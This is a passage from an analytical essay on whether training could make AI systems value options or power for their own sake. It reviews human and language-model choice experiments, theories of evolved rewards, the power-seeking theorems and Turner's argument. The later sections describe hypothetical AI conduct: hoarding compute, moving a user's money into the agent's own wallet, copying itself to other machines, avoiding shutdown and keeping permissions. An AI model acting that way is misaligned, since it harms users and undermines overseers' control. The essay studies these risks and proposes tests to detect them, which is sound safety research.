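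It is less clear why the extra value would last. In the standard model, a person who expects 1.05 and receives 1 has a prediction error of −0.05. With a learning rate of 0.1, less than one percent of the excess would remain after 48 trials. The explanation could still work if people attach the value to choosing in general and revise it very slowly, which would make it a habit. Otherwise, they must experience choosing as a reward in itself, so that there is no disappointment to learn from, and this would be an intrinsic taste that began as a useful means.

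Romaniuk and colleagues looked for conditioned value in brain scans. They used a learning model to estimate how much value each person had attached to the cues that announced a choice or no choice, then searched for brain activity that followed those estimates. Across the whole group, they found no difference between the two kinds of cue. But they did find differences linked to how autonomous people said they were, which went in opposite directions in two brain regions. This is weak support for conditioned value, especially since choosing earned people more points in that experiment.

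No account of learning yet explains the preference under certainty well, so something inborn may be responsible.

### Language models and their own choices

Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters*, looked for unequal learning in language models. They studied in-context learning, in which a model adapts to information in its prompt without any change to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In the prompt, they described a visit to a casino with two slot machines, listed the results so far and asked which machine to play next. They then estimated the learning rates that best explained the model's choices.

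The main model was Claude-1.2, although Schubert and colleagues call it Claude v1.3 in an earlier preprint. In the basic game, its learning rate was 0.86 after results that were better than expected and 0.08 after results that were worse. When the prompt also showed what the machine it hadn't chosen would have paid, the model learned more from that machine's bad results than from its good ones. In effect, the model gave more weight to results that supported its choice.

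To test the role of agency, the researchers mixed the model's own plays with results introduced by the words "someone else played". For its own plays, the learning rates were 0.36 after good news and 0.08 after bad. For the other player's results, a single rate fitted best, so the bias disappeared. Under the formula for unequal rates, a learner with rates of 0.36 and 0.08 that had played a machine itself would value it as though it won 82 percent of the time, when it actually wins half the time.

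However, the model's plays differed from the other player's in more than who chose. The prompt told the model that the other player's winnings would not count towards its total. The other player also used both machines equally often, while the model could concentrate on one. The experiment never let the model choose between playing and having someone else play, so it shows a bias in learning about chosen options but does not measure a free-choice premium.

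Schubert and colleagues repeated the basic game with Claude-2.1, Claude-3 Haiku, GPT-4 and four versions of Llama 2, and found unequal learning in all seven. Two of the Llama models were trained only to predict text, and not on reward. This suggests that training on text prediction is enough to produce the bias, perhaps because people's writing about their decisions contains it.

Training on reward can also produce this learning bias. The researchers trained small neural networks from scratch on many slot-machine games with random odds, using a policy and a critic, and then froze the weights. The networks also learned more from good news than from bad news about machines they had chosen, but learned equally from both when the choice was forced.

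Schubert and colleagues argue that the bias may be rational because it can help a learner tell options apart. In their poorer casinos, the machines won 40 and 10 percent of the time, a gap of 0.30. With learning rates of 0.2 and 0.1, the formula widens the gap between the learned values to 0.39. In the richer casinos, where the machines won 90 and 60 percent of the time, it narrows the gap to 0.20. So where wins are rare, a network could learn the bias because it leads to better choices.

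*Bias or Optimality* (Godara, 2025) raises the possibility that learners are not biased toward good news. A learner that uses probability theory correctly gives each new result less weight as evidence accumulates. In a simple two-option game, its learning rate is 1/3 for the first result and 1/13 after ten results, for good and bad news alike. When Godara fitted a model with constant learning rates to the choices of such a learner, the rate for good news came out higher. A learner whose rate falls over time switches options less often, and a model with constant rates can reproduce this only by giving bad news less weight.

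The objection applies most clearly to the networks trained from scratch, since Schubert and colleagues expect them to approximate exactly this kind of learner. It may also apply to the language models. But Godara's analysis concentrates on games that reveal both outcomes, and it does not explain why the bias would disappear when the plays are someone else's. Cockburn's main result does not depend on fitted learning rates, because people chose directly between characters with identical histories.

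Other experiments with language models show the same general pattern but do not settle its cause. *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) found a strong bias towards good news in almost all of seven well-known models, though it used the same kind of game and the two teams overlap. *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (2024) found that learning models with separate learning rates, or with a separate setting for how strictly choices follow values, usually fitted better than those with one of each.

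Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3 and GPT-5.2 in a game where the better option changed from time to time. The models almost always chose the same option again after a win and were slow to switch after a loss. A simple tendency to repeat earlier choices could produce the same pattern. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) describes models that nearly always began with the option labelled X and stuck with it after a few early wins, although the alternative was rewarded just as often. Neither experiment compared free choices with forced ones.

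An experiment without rewards offers a closer parallel to the agency result. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models about the latitude of cities, then let them revise their answers after receiving advice. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13.1 percent of the time when it could see its first answer, and 32.5 percent of the time when the researchers had hidden it. Models did not show this tendency to keep an answer when it was attributed to another model. Language models can evidently treat their own choices differently from those of others, but favoring a choice already made is different from wanting to make more choices.

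### Which mechanisms current training shares

Whether training itself could create a preference for choice depends on how it uses reward. *On the normative advantages of dopamine and striatal opponency* models the brain's reward circuits as a critic and two actors, one each for the go and no-go pathways. The training algorithm PPO has a critic and one actor, the policy, while GRPO has only the policy.

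Amplification needs a contrast between free and forced actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning on a language model's own attempts lacks this contrast because the model generates every action that training reinforces. The instructions and tool results in its transcript come from elsewhere, but training normally doesn't reward the model for producing them. If wins counted double for every action, the learned value of all options with even odds would rise from 0.5 to 0.67, and none would gain an advantage over the others. But the learner would come to prefer some uncertain payoffs to certain ones. For example, it would choose a 50 percent chance of 1, which it values at 0.67, over a certain 0.6.

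In its basic form, GRPO doesn't give successes double weight either. It scores each attempt by how many standard deviations its reward lies above or below the average for a group of attempts at the same problem. If four of eight attempts succeed and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, each success scores +1 and each failure −1. If the model asks for a permission it doesn't need in two successes and two failures, the credit and blame for asking cancel out. If it happens to ask in three successes and one failure, asking gets a net credit of +2, but these chance imbalances should average out over many groups unless asking is associated with success.

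Maximization bias appears most clearly in game-playing agents that use Q-learning. It can also affect methods with both a policy and a critic, as *Maxmin Q-learning* notes, particularly when training steers the policy towards whatever the critic rates highest. PPO's critic instead estimates how well the current policy will do on average. It can misjudge a situation with many options, but it doesn't take a maximum, which would push its estimates systematically too high. GRPO doesn't estimate future values, so it has no such estimates to take a maximum over.

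A critic can, however, give options something like conditioned value. Suppose it predicts a reward of 0.5 at the start of a task, and 0.8 once the agent has extra tools, because tools like these have usually helped. This time they are useless and the final reward is 0.5. Ignoring discounting, the agent receives a credit of +0.3 for getting the tools and a penalty of −0.3 for what it does next. After enough similar tasks, the critic's estimate falls to 0.5 and the credit stops. By then the policy may have learned to collect tools, and if collecting them doesn't reduce the reward, the corrected critic doesn't penalize it. The policy can also come to pursue something other than what the critic assigns high value to, as happened in agents trained on the video game CoinRun.

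The parallel with conditioned value fails at the second step, where the learned value of a cue can start to count as reward for an animal. In standard training, a scoring system outside the model supplies the reward, and the critic's estimates do not add to it. A model might still learn to pursue options, but only through its policy, without changing what earns reward.

Because the brain keeps learning, a person who does well by choosing today may like choosing a little more tomorrow. A language model's weights, however, usually stay fixed after training, so success with options can influence it during use only through the text in its context. During a long task, that text includes a record of the model's own actions and their results, alongside what others did. The model then has the free/forced contrast that was missing from training, and a bias like the one Schubert and colleagues found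 could operate. Its effect would end with the task unless the model saved notes for later.

Fixed weights also prevent lasting correction. If a model has a preference for options when training ends, encountering useless ones may lead it to seek options less within one task, but it will start the next task with the same preference until its developer trains it again.

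## Why evolution might build in a taste for options, and what takes its place in AI training

If choosing were rewarding from birth, it would be easy to explain why people in the picture experiment steadily preferred the free route, because every choice would deliver the extra reward they expected. Evolution could have supplied such a reward.

### Why selection favours liking what usually helps

Natural selection depends on survival and reproduction, which are poor signals for an individual to learn from. An animal makes far more decisions than it has offspring, and it learns nothing from its own death. Its genes also cannot hold a separate response for every situation. But selection can favour animals that like what usually helps them and dislike what usually harms them. As Salge and colleagues point out, a burnt animal feels pain and moves away without working out how fire affects its chances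 of survival.

*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) suggests that one very general drive could help individuals of every species: "everything else being equal, keep your options open." For example, high status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, money lets a person do more things, and players of the board game Othello should seek positions that leave them more moves.

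This idea became the behavioural empowerment hypothesis, which is that organisms with no specific goal behave as if they were maximising empowerment. With a drive this general, selection would not have to shape a separate response to each situation. The drive would also keep working as bodies changed, because what counts as control stays the same even when a new limb or sense changes how much of it an animal has.

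Klyubin and colleagues calculated empowerment in small simulated worlds to see whether it picks out useful places. In a maze of 100 cells, the cells with the highest empowerment over ten moves were roughly those with the shortest average distance to all the others. An agent that kept its options open would therefore wait in a good starting place for almost any destination. On open ground, an agent could reach 61 cells in five moves, so its empowerment was 5.93 bits. Near a box that it could push, its empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits, because it could also influence where the box ended up. The box did not increase the agent's empowerment if the agent couldn't see it.

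These calculations show why such a drive would be useful, but they do not simulate evolution. In the weak version of the hypothesis, animals only act as if they were maximising empowerment, while in the strong version they actually compute it. An animal with separate likings for food, status and safety would fit the weak version without caring about options. An intrinsic taste for options would require something closer to the strong version, which Salge and colleagues do not propose for living things.

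*Free Will Belief as a Consequence of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Rehn, 2021) offers a different reason for evolution to make freedom attractive. Rehn measures freedom by how undecided an agent is. Two equally attractive actions give 1 bit of freedom, and a choice that the agent is 99 percent sure to make one way gives about 0.1 bits. When several actions look equally good, an animal loses little by trying an unfamiliar one, so a liking for such situations would lead it to places where it can learn without losing much. For example, a diner with no strong preference, unlike one on a strict diet, can try a new dish and perhaps find a favourite.

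Rehn presents this as a hypothesis and reports no experiment, but the picture experiment allows a rough check. In the rounds with certain rewards, one free picture was plainly better than the other, so people had very little freedom in Rehn's sense. When every picture gave a reward half the time, they had close to a full bit of freedom. If the hypothesis is right, the preference for choosing should have been much stronger in the second case, but it was about the same in both.

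### Searching for the best reward

Researchers can simulate whether selection would turn a useful activity into a reward. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) separated an agent's fitness from what it experiences as reward. They ran the same simple learner for a simulated lifetime with each of thousands of reward functions and looked for the one that produced the highest fitness.

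In one experiment, only eating counted toward fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions. Every one that led to higher fitness than the best function based on eating alone also penalized thirst. The penalty had to be about the right size, because an agent rewarded too much for being free of thirst neglected to eat.

The boxes experiment comes closer to play. An agent lives in a small grid of four connected rooms, with a box in each of two corners. A closed box contains food, but the food escapes unless the agent eats it immediately after opening the box. An open box closes after ten steps on average. Each meal adds one to the agent's fitness, but opening a box adds nothing. The agent learns by Q-learning and has to find out where the boxes are.

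In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Singh, Lewis and colleagues report a search of 54,000 reward functions for this world. The best one gave the agent a reward of 0.7 or 0.3 for eating, depending on whether the other box was open. It also gave 0.1 or 0.2 for opening a box while hungry, even before the agent ate, and subtracted between 0.01 and 0.05 for every other hungry moment. With this reward, the agent ran back and forth between the boxes and ate from both. An agent given the best reward based only on eating mostly stayed beside one box, waiting for it to close, and ate less over its lifetime. Other reward functions made the agent open boxes even more often, but then it did not take the time to eat.

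In a second version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps. The best reward function again rewarded opening them, and the agent kept doing so the whole time they were empty. When food appeared, it had already learned where to go and what to do.

That persistence separates an inborn reward from a learned value. A bell loses its value when food stops following it, but here opening a box was itself rewarding, even when the box was empty. Singh and colleagues contrast this with "shaping" rewards, hints that programmers add to speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best. The influence of those hints eventually disappears as the agent learns, so they would be useless to an agent that had to keep opening boxes for 10,000 steps.

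The search could find a liking for boxes only because the researchers let the reward depend on boxes. They did not let it depend on the number of available choices. So the experiment shows that selection can make a learner pursue a useful means for its own sake, but not that selection would do this for options.

### Why the benefit depends on the learner's limits

With enough time in a stable world, the agent in the boxes experiment could have learned the best behaviour from a reward given only for eating. The extra reward helped because the agent's life was too short for that. In a second experiment by Singh and colleagues, the agent was limited by how it understood its world. The agent, a bird, searched three corridors for a worm that it could see only when standing on it, and after each meal a new worm appeared in one of the other two corridors. The bird planned ahead, but it kept no record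 of where it had just looked, so it went on expecting food where it had found some before.

Over 10,000 steps, a bird rewarded only for eating ate about 1 worm on average, because it usually got stuck. A bird that moved at random ate about 61. With the best reward function, the bird ate about 409. That function gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to doing something the bird had not done recently in that spot. The bird could therefore get almost seven times as much reward for exploring as for eating, although only eating counted toward fitness.

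Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, then varied the limits. They let the bird see the worm but restricted how many steps ahead it could plan. A bird that couldn't plan at all acted randomly whatever its reward. With eight or more steps, it could always plan a route to the worm, and the exploration reward didn't help. Between these extremes, the reward helped a great deal, in some cases as much as two more steps of planning. When they hid the worm again, a bird with the best exploration reward got 0.075 worms per step, while an agent that could keep track of where it had already looked got 0.115.

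A built-in liking for something useful makes up for what a learner cannot work out. Our ancestors had short lives and limited foresight, so a liking for options could have served them well. A capable planner has less need of one, because it can judge which options will help and ignore the rest. As AI systems get better at planning, instrumental option-seeking therefore becomes more likely, but one reason for training to produce intrinsic option-seeking becomes weaker.

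### Whether people are born with it

People's wish for control, like the pigeons' preference for choice, could be inborn, learned from experience, or both. For example, people avoid injury both because pain is unpleasant from birth and because they know a broken leg would spoil a holiday.

There is a good case that the drive to explore is inborn. Singh and colleagues review older experiments in which hungry rats explored unfamiliar places instead of eating, and monkeys pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Children explore so soon after birth that they have had little time to learn that exploring leads to food or comfort. A learned reward also normally loses its appeal unless it is paired with food again, but the chance to explore stays rewarding without this.

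Infants seem to enjoy making things happen, too. *Curiosity and the desire for agency* describes work by Sullivan and Lewis in which infants as young as four months enjoyed a small reward only when their own actions produced it. According to *Neonates' responses to repeated exposure to a still face*, infants aged 6 to 12 weeks become upset when they watch a recording of their mother, which doesn't respond to them, and happily engage with her again when the live picture returns.

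By that age, though, infants have had weeks in which crying brought an adult. Sullivan, Nimmapirat and Fiedler (2026) suggest in *A framework for infants' emerging affect-cognition interface* that newborns probably do not yet evaluate events this way. In the following weeks, infants begin to notice connections between their actions and what happens, sometimes after three to six minutes of experience. From about three months, they quickly notice when a connection changes. Either a drive that matures after birth or fast learning would fit this timetable.

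Infants who have had little freedom to move provide a more informative test. *Effects of Gahvora Cradling on Learning, Motor Behavior, and Expression of Affect* (Karasik, Robinson and Dodojonova, 2026) reports on 26 three-month-olds in Tajikistan, where families keep infants this age bound in a cradle for 18 to 22 hours a day. The researchers tied a ribbon from one ankle to a hanging mobile, so that kicking moved the mobile. The infants came to kick more with that leg than with the other, and their unhappy sounds increased sharply when the researchers disconnected the ribbon.

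Only 14 of the 26 infants reached the usual standard for learning, a kicking rate at least one and a half times their starting rate, compared with 80 to 90 percent of infants in North American samples. The study also had no comparison group whose kicks never moved the mobile, so tiredness may explain some of the crying. Still, the infants reacted to losing control of the mobile after very little practice in moving objects with their legs. But they had plenty of experience influencing people, because their caregivers responded to them even in the cradle.

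None of these experiments offers an infant a choice between several options, though an infant whose leg moves a mobile does have control over it. *Choice, control, and animal welfare* summarises an argument by Leotti and colleagues that choice has become a biological need because control helps animals survive. But it adds that most of the research concerns whether animals can start or stop something pleasant or unpleasant, which is also control rather than a choice between options. The distinction matters because adults in the picture experiment still preferred the free route when random swaps took away most of their control over the result.

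The evidence therefore favours an inborn liking for exploring, and perhaps for making things happen, but it doesn't settle whether the taste for choice is inborn or learned. If it is inborn, the second of the four premises fails, and human behaviour is weak evidence of what reward learning produces by itself. If people learn it during life from more basic rewards, there is a stronger case for expecting it in AI systems, provided their training resembles the way people learn it.

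### What stands in for evolution

AI systems have no ancestors that survived because they liked options. Instead, their developers decide what earns reward. Singh and colleagues quote the standard textbook advice that developers should use reward to tell a robot what to achieve, not how. Developers sometimes depart from this advice because success at the final goal is too rare to learn from, which is also why selection favours indirect drives. When OpenAI trained agents to play the video game Dota 2, it rewarded them for winning and for events during the game, such as gaining gold. An agent whose reward depended only on winning or losing learned about ten times more slowly.

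An agent trained this way might well pursue gold for its own sake. Since it was rewarded partly for gold, this would be unsurprising and would not be evidence that reward learning creates such tastes on its own.

Exploration bonuses can come even closer to rewarding choice itself. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, a family of methods common in robotics, the programmer adds a bonus for keeping the agent's future actions varied. Suppose the bonus has a weight of 0.1. A situation with one action that leads to a reward of 1 is worth 1, but a situation with two such actions is worth

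1 + 0.1 × ln 2 ≈ 1.07

The bonus therefore makes the agent give up a little reward to reach the situation with two actions, so the programmer has built in a free-choice premium. This premium almost vanishes when one action is clearly better than the other, so the bonus would not reproduce what people did when the reward was certain.

Developers also compare different versions of a model, keep those that perform best and build on them. This is the part of AI development most like natural selection, but it involves far fewer candidates. Testing 54,000 reward functions is practical in a tiny grid but not with large models. Selection among training runs could preserve a taste for options that arose in some other way, if the versions that had it scored well, but it is unlikely to produce a finely balanced drive from scratch.

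### The dispute over the evolution analogy

Some writers on AI risk make a broader comparison between evolution and AI training, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest, has long done. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproductive success, yet people use contraception and pursue money, art and influence. Training selects AI systems for reward, so they too may end up pursuing something other than reward. Options and control would be natural candidates because they help with so many tasks.

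In a 2023 essay, the AI researcher Quintin Pope argued that this compares the wrong processes. Evolution selected genes that shape the brain's initial wiring, its rewards and its way of learning, and each person's goals then developed through a lifetime of experience. AI training directly adjusts the parameters that determine a model's behaviour, over many small steps, so the better comparison is with learning during a lifetime. Pope also argued that contraception is a poor example of training that failed to carry over to new conditions, because people today learned their goals in the modern environment, from different experiences than their ancestors had.

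Alex Turner argues that a gene cannot easily attach reward to an idea such as freedom, because the idea forms during life, in connections that differ from brain to brain. Genes can more easily attach reward to simple signals, such as sweetness, from which the brain learns to value other things. If this is right, much of what people value is learned, perhaps including their taste for options. Turner's objection to reasoning from evolution would then make human reward learning more relevant to AI.

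The point applies less strongly to control than to freedom in the abstract. A brain could produce a reward signal whenever its movements predicted what it sensed next, without first having a concept of control. The infants kicking at the mobile behaved as if something like this were happening.

Defenders of the comparison can accept that evolution and AI training work differently, because they need evolution only as an example of a process that selected hard for one result and produced agents that want other things. They can also argue that training corresponds to evolution, the weights to genes, and a long task to a lifetime. Language models learn from the text in front of them while their weights stay fixed, as the slot-machine experiments showed. GRPO strengthens the parallel because, in its basic form, it gives one score to a whole attempt, much as fitness sums up a whole life.

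If that is the right comparison, the simulations by Singh and colleagues suggest that training could favour models that gather access and tools out of habit, as long as doing so helped across most tasks and the models were poor at judging when it would. But developers, unlike evolution, can include many tasks in which extra access is useless or counterproductive, and can change the reward when they see a tendency they don't want. The comparison is therefore a reason to look for a taste for options in trained models, but estimating how likely one is would require details of the tasks and rewards.

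Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, rejects the comparison at a more basic level, arguing that real motivation needs a body whose physical fluctuations help to generate its actions. Digital computers suppress such fluctuations as noise. On this view, today's AI systems want nothing, and Kiefer thinks they are unlikely to become successful schemers by themselves. Even if Kiefer is right about wanting, a system with no desires could still keep collecting permissions it doesn't need, and intrinsic option-seeking in the sense used here requires only that the behaviour persists.

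### Copying people

AI systems can acquire the human attitude to freedom from human writing, whatever the origin of that attitude. Prisoners in stories want to escape, and advice columnists tell readers to keep their options open. A model that predicts such text well has to represent these attitudes. When developers then train it to act as an assistant, it may draw on them to fill out the character it plays. In that case evolution would have influenced the model through human writing, even if reward learning alone never produces a taste for options.

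A model that copies an attitude from human writing may not copy the behaviour that goes with it. People write a lot about liberty but hardly ever about giving up a few points to choose their own picture on a screen, so a model could praise freedom and still ignore permission to do something useless to it. Human writing also contains mixed attitudes to freedom, with characters who find choices exhausting, loyal servants, soldiers who follow orders and fictional robots that rebel. The attitude a model shows may depend heavily on which character the prompt or later training brings out.

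If a model picked up a taste for options from text, the taste should appear before any reinforcement learning and change when the model plays a different character. A taste produced by reward should grow during reinforcement learning, especially in models whose training tasks often made extra options useful. Researchers could distinguish the two by training some copies of one text-trained model on tasks where options help and other copies on tasks where they don't, then testing all the copies on tasks where options are useless.

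## The argument that training turns a useful means into an end

Options help with so many goals that an AI system could learn to collect them without valuing them for their own sake. Several theorems formalize this idea and appear in arguments that advanced AI will seek power. The theorems describe options only as a means, so they cannot show that training makes a system value options as ends. Turner, who helped prove some of the theorems, later argued separately that training might do this.

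### What the theorems prove

Suppose an agent can turn left, towards a single outcome, or right, towards a junction from which it can reach any one of three others. We don't know what the agent wants, so we treat the rewards of the four outcomes as independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have no chance of happening, and each outcome is equally likely to be the best. The chance that the best outcome lies to the right is therefore

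3 / (1 + 3) = 3/4

The agent in this example usually turns right because its favourite outcome is usually there, not because it cares about having three options. At the junction, it takes that outcome and gives up the other two.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* extends this reasoning to larger environments without assuming that rewards are random. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 5, 2 and 0, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and in 18 of those the largest reward lies to the right. The paper proves that when one branch of an environment contains a copy of everything in another, at least as many of these rearrangements favour the larger branch as the smaller one. In Pac-Man, for example, an agent that lets a ghost catch it ends up in one final state, while an agent that stays alive can still reach thousands of others. Most ways of rewarding those states favour staying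 alive, at least for an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward.

The paper defines the power of a situation as, roughly, how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a single outcome has a power of 1/2 and a free choice among three outcomes has a power of 3/4. Seeking power in this sense is not always the best policy. In one small environment, an agent can move to a situation with a power of 3/4 or to one with a power of 2/3, and the second move is best for two thirds of reward functions because the first is usually a detour.

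These results apply to optimal behaviour in finite environments that the agent can observe completely. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops optimality and requires only that changing a setting, such as the reward function, can redirect the agent. Suppose an agent can turn left towards one outcome or right towards three, and whenever it turns left, swapping the left outcome's reward with that of any right-hand outcome would make it turn right. If no two of these swaps, even from different starting arrangements, produce the same arrangement of the rewards, then at least three times as many arrangements send the agent right as send it left. An agent that turned left whatever the rewards would not meet the condition.

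An agent must also be able to reach the larger set of outcomes. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the first room contains a key, and the rooms beyond it contain a sword. If an agent stays in the first room because the key earns more reward, swapping the two items' rewards should make it leave to find the sword. But this works only if the training method explores well enough to find the sword. Agents trained with DQN, an early form of Q-learning for neural networks, don't leave the first room whatever the rewards are. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be easier to redirect and so will produce stronger tendencies to seek power.

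Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask what happens to these tendencies after training. They assume that the agent learns a goal, which may differ from the reward it received. Many goals would have led to the same behaviour during training because they differ only in situations that the agent never encountered, and the paper assumes that the agent learns one of these goals at random. The agent then faces an unfamiliar situation where it can shut down or carry on. Shutting down brings a reward only once, but the agent can return to some other states repeatedly. If there are n such states and the agent gives enough weight to later rewards, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown. This minimum is again 3/4 with three such states, and 90 percent with nine.

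The proof also requires that rewards are never negative, and that the agent cannot return from the unfamiliar situation to anything it saw in training. The first requirement matters because an agent that received a small negative reward for every further step might prefer to shut down.

None of these theorems rewards the agent for having options as such. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, analyses an agent with random goals that always picks the path with the best expected outcome. If one path offers everything another does and more, the agent is more likely to take it. But when the extra options include nothing better, the two paths are equally good and the agent picks one at random. In the simplest rounds of the picture experiment, such an agent would have taken the free route half the time, while people took it 66 percent of the time. The theorems therefore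 do not explain the free-choice premium, and they give no reason to expect one in AI systems.

### How well the theorems predict behaviour

The philosopher David Thorstad is a persistent critic of the theorems, even when they are read only as claims about options as a means. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates the claim that power would help with many goals from the claims that many agents would pursue it and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Agents usually have several goals, so the first claim does not imply the others. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but he writes that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people.

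Thorstad mainly objects to how the proofs count rearrangements. He gives a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but being able to swap them on paper does not mean that he could easily have grown up with those values. If we add blackmail and murder to the list, far more rearrangements favour crime, but he is no more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, the share of reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown may differ greatly from the share of trained agents that would avoid it.

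Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how someone models the environment. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large, inescapable network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that entering it is optimal for most reward functions, which would give designers an easy way to make agents safe. If an agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, the number of states was never a good guide to its behaviour.

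*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), an earlier version of the criticism, adds that the theorems ignore the judgment of the people who design AI systems. Krakovna and Kramar's result partly answers this objection, because it covers only goals that fit the behaviour designers rewarded. But it assumes that the agent learns one of those goals at random, which Thorstad disputes. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* acknowledges that designers will try to choose good rewards, but says that good ones may be hard to find.

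Tarsney defends a more limited claim than the one Thorstad attacks. If a resource widens what an agent can bring about in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, an agent with almost any goal has a reason to take it, even at a small risk. Tarsney concedes that real choices are rarely like this, because most actions close off some possibilities while opening others.

Having more options also does not always make a path more attractive. In one of Tarsney's examples, going up leads to outcomes A, B and C with chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Although going down gives more options, an agent should do so only if it prefers B to A. An agent that prefers A to B should go up. With random goals, the two preferences are equally likely. Tarsney concludes that the usefulness of power is a better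 guide to behaviour when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow finds that an agent with random desires has two opposing biases about an action that keeps more choices open. It is biased towards the action because more plans begin with it, and against the action because those plans leave more to chance. Gallow does not know which bias would be stronger in a particular decision.

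The theorems establish that options are useful for many goals in many environments, which few people doubted, and they show exactly when this holds. We can learn much less from them about what a particular training process will produce. Turner has accepted part of this criticism. He now thinks that concentrating on optimal policies was a mistake and that his first paper wrongly treated reward as what a trained agent tries to get, but he still finds the theorems informative about agents that plan towards goals of their own. His argument for intrinsic power-seeking instead starts from the view that reward strengthens whatever produced the successful behaviour.

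### From useful to wanted

Turner set out this argument in 2024. In slightly simplified form, it runs as follows:

1. People will set up AI systems to complete tasks reliably and without supervision.
2. Doing so will strengthen the behaviour that gets tasks done and extend it to new situations.
3. Many tasks involve gaining some kind of power.
4. The systems will complete those tasks by gaining it.
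5. Training will therefore reinforce their power-seeking actions again and again.
6. What it reinforces will probably include a tendency to gain power for the system's own sake, and not only for the user's benefit.

Turner concludes that the system will probably seek power for itself when it can, though one version of the essay says only that there is a "decent chance" of this.

"Power" here includes ordinary things a coding agent may need, such as permission to change a file or more computing time to finish an experiment. Agents that get these things will complete more tasks, so premises 3 to 5 are plausible for much agent training. The premises require only that options often helped in the tasks the system trained on, whereas the theorems require options to help with most conceivable goals. The argument also does not require the system to make long-term plans.

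Turner describes a mild and a serious form of the tendency. In the mild form, an AI system reserves slightly more computing power than it needs, negotiates too aggressively while trying to make money, and moves a little of the user's money into its own Bitcoin wallet. Apart from the wallet, each decision could pass for an innocent mistake, and only the overall pattern would reveal the bias. In the serious form, the system copies itself to other computers in case something happens to the original, and explains that this lets it serve the user better. Turner adds that such a system might sincerely care about people and believe its own explanation.

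Turner compares this with sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. People train chatbots to give answers that raters approve of. Agreeing with a rater's beliefs is easy to try and often wins approval, so training reinforces it across many conversations. The chatbot learns to echo the user's opinions as well as answer questions. Turner expects agent training to reinforce gaining power in the same way, because it is also easy to try and helps with many different tasks.

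The comparison supports the claim that a model can generalise a rewarded behaviour widely, but it gives less support to the claim that the model comes to value that behaviour for its own sake. When a chatbot flatters a new user, the flattery may still earn approval and so still be useful. A closer comparison would be a chatbot that kept flattering people after long experience with raters who marked it down for flattery.

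Turner also made two predictions, which he described as imprecise. He predicted that AI agents would be easier to steer towards seeking power than towards other goals, and that they would seek power in situations unlike those in training, in ways that don't seem to serve any larger plan. He expected both to apply to systems built within three years, so they cover the language-model agents that researchers are testing now. He accepted that if the predictions failed, that would be some evidence against his view.

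The prediction about steering is a weak test. A model might be easy to steer towards power because power helps with most instructions, or because its training data includes many stories about ambitious characters. Power-seeking without a larger plan is a stronger test, but only if researchers can rule out ordinary uses for what the agent collects.

### A taste or a sensible habit

Gwern's comparison of spare computing power with insurance was part of a broader objection that keeping a reserve is sensible even when an agent cannot say what it will use the reserve for. A language model receives a huge variety of tasks from many people, hardware fails, and plans go wrong, so an agent that never kept anything in reserve would be a poor agent for any purpose. Gwern thought that both of Turner's predictions had already come true, and that anyone should expect this of a flexible, intelligent system.

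Turner replied that the agent as a whole would want power as an end rather than as a step in a larger plan. As a compromise, another reader suggested that an AI system might tend to seek too much power because gaining it has worked so often, even when the system would do better to use the power it has. This tendency resembles an option bonus, and it makes the dispute easier to test because researchers can look for the point at which the agent stops seeking more power.

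Suppose spare computing time costs an agent 1 point and saves a task worth 50 points whenever the main hardware fails. If the hardware fails in 4 percent of tasks, buying the spare time brings an average gain of

0.04 × 50 − 1 = 1 point

Both accounts predict that a well-trained agent will buy spare time when it fails in 4 percent of tasks. If the agent then moves to better hardware and learns that it fails in only 1 percent, buying spare time loses half a point on average. An agent that buys out of a sensible habit should stop once it has taken in the new failure rate. An agent that also values having spare time at 0.7 points should keep buying unless the average loss rises above 0.7. If the failure rate stayed at 4 percent, both agents would keep buying, so no amount of observation would tell them apart.

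Researchers could also vary who ends up with the resource, using a task that would go equally well whether an account was in the user's name or the agent's. An agent with the sensible habit Gwern describes would have no reason to prefer its own name, but an agent that tends to gain power for itself would. The Bitcoin wallet is Turner's most telling example because moving the user's money into the agent's own wallet would be hard to defend as a generally useful habit, whereas keeping a reserve for the user's project would be prudent.

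The end of a task offers a similar test. An agent that has finished its last task has no practical reason to keep its permissions. If it keeps them when returning them is easy, and especially if it takes extra steps to avoid returning them, it more likely wants power for its own sake. The test works only if the agent believes the task is its last, since otherwise it might keep its permissions to prepare for the next one.

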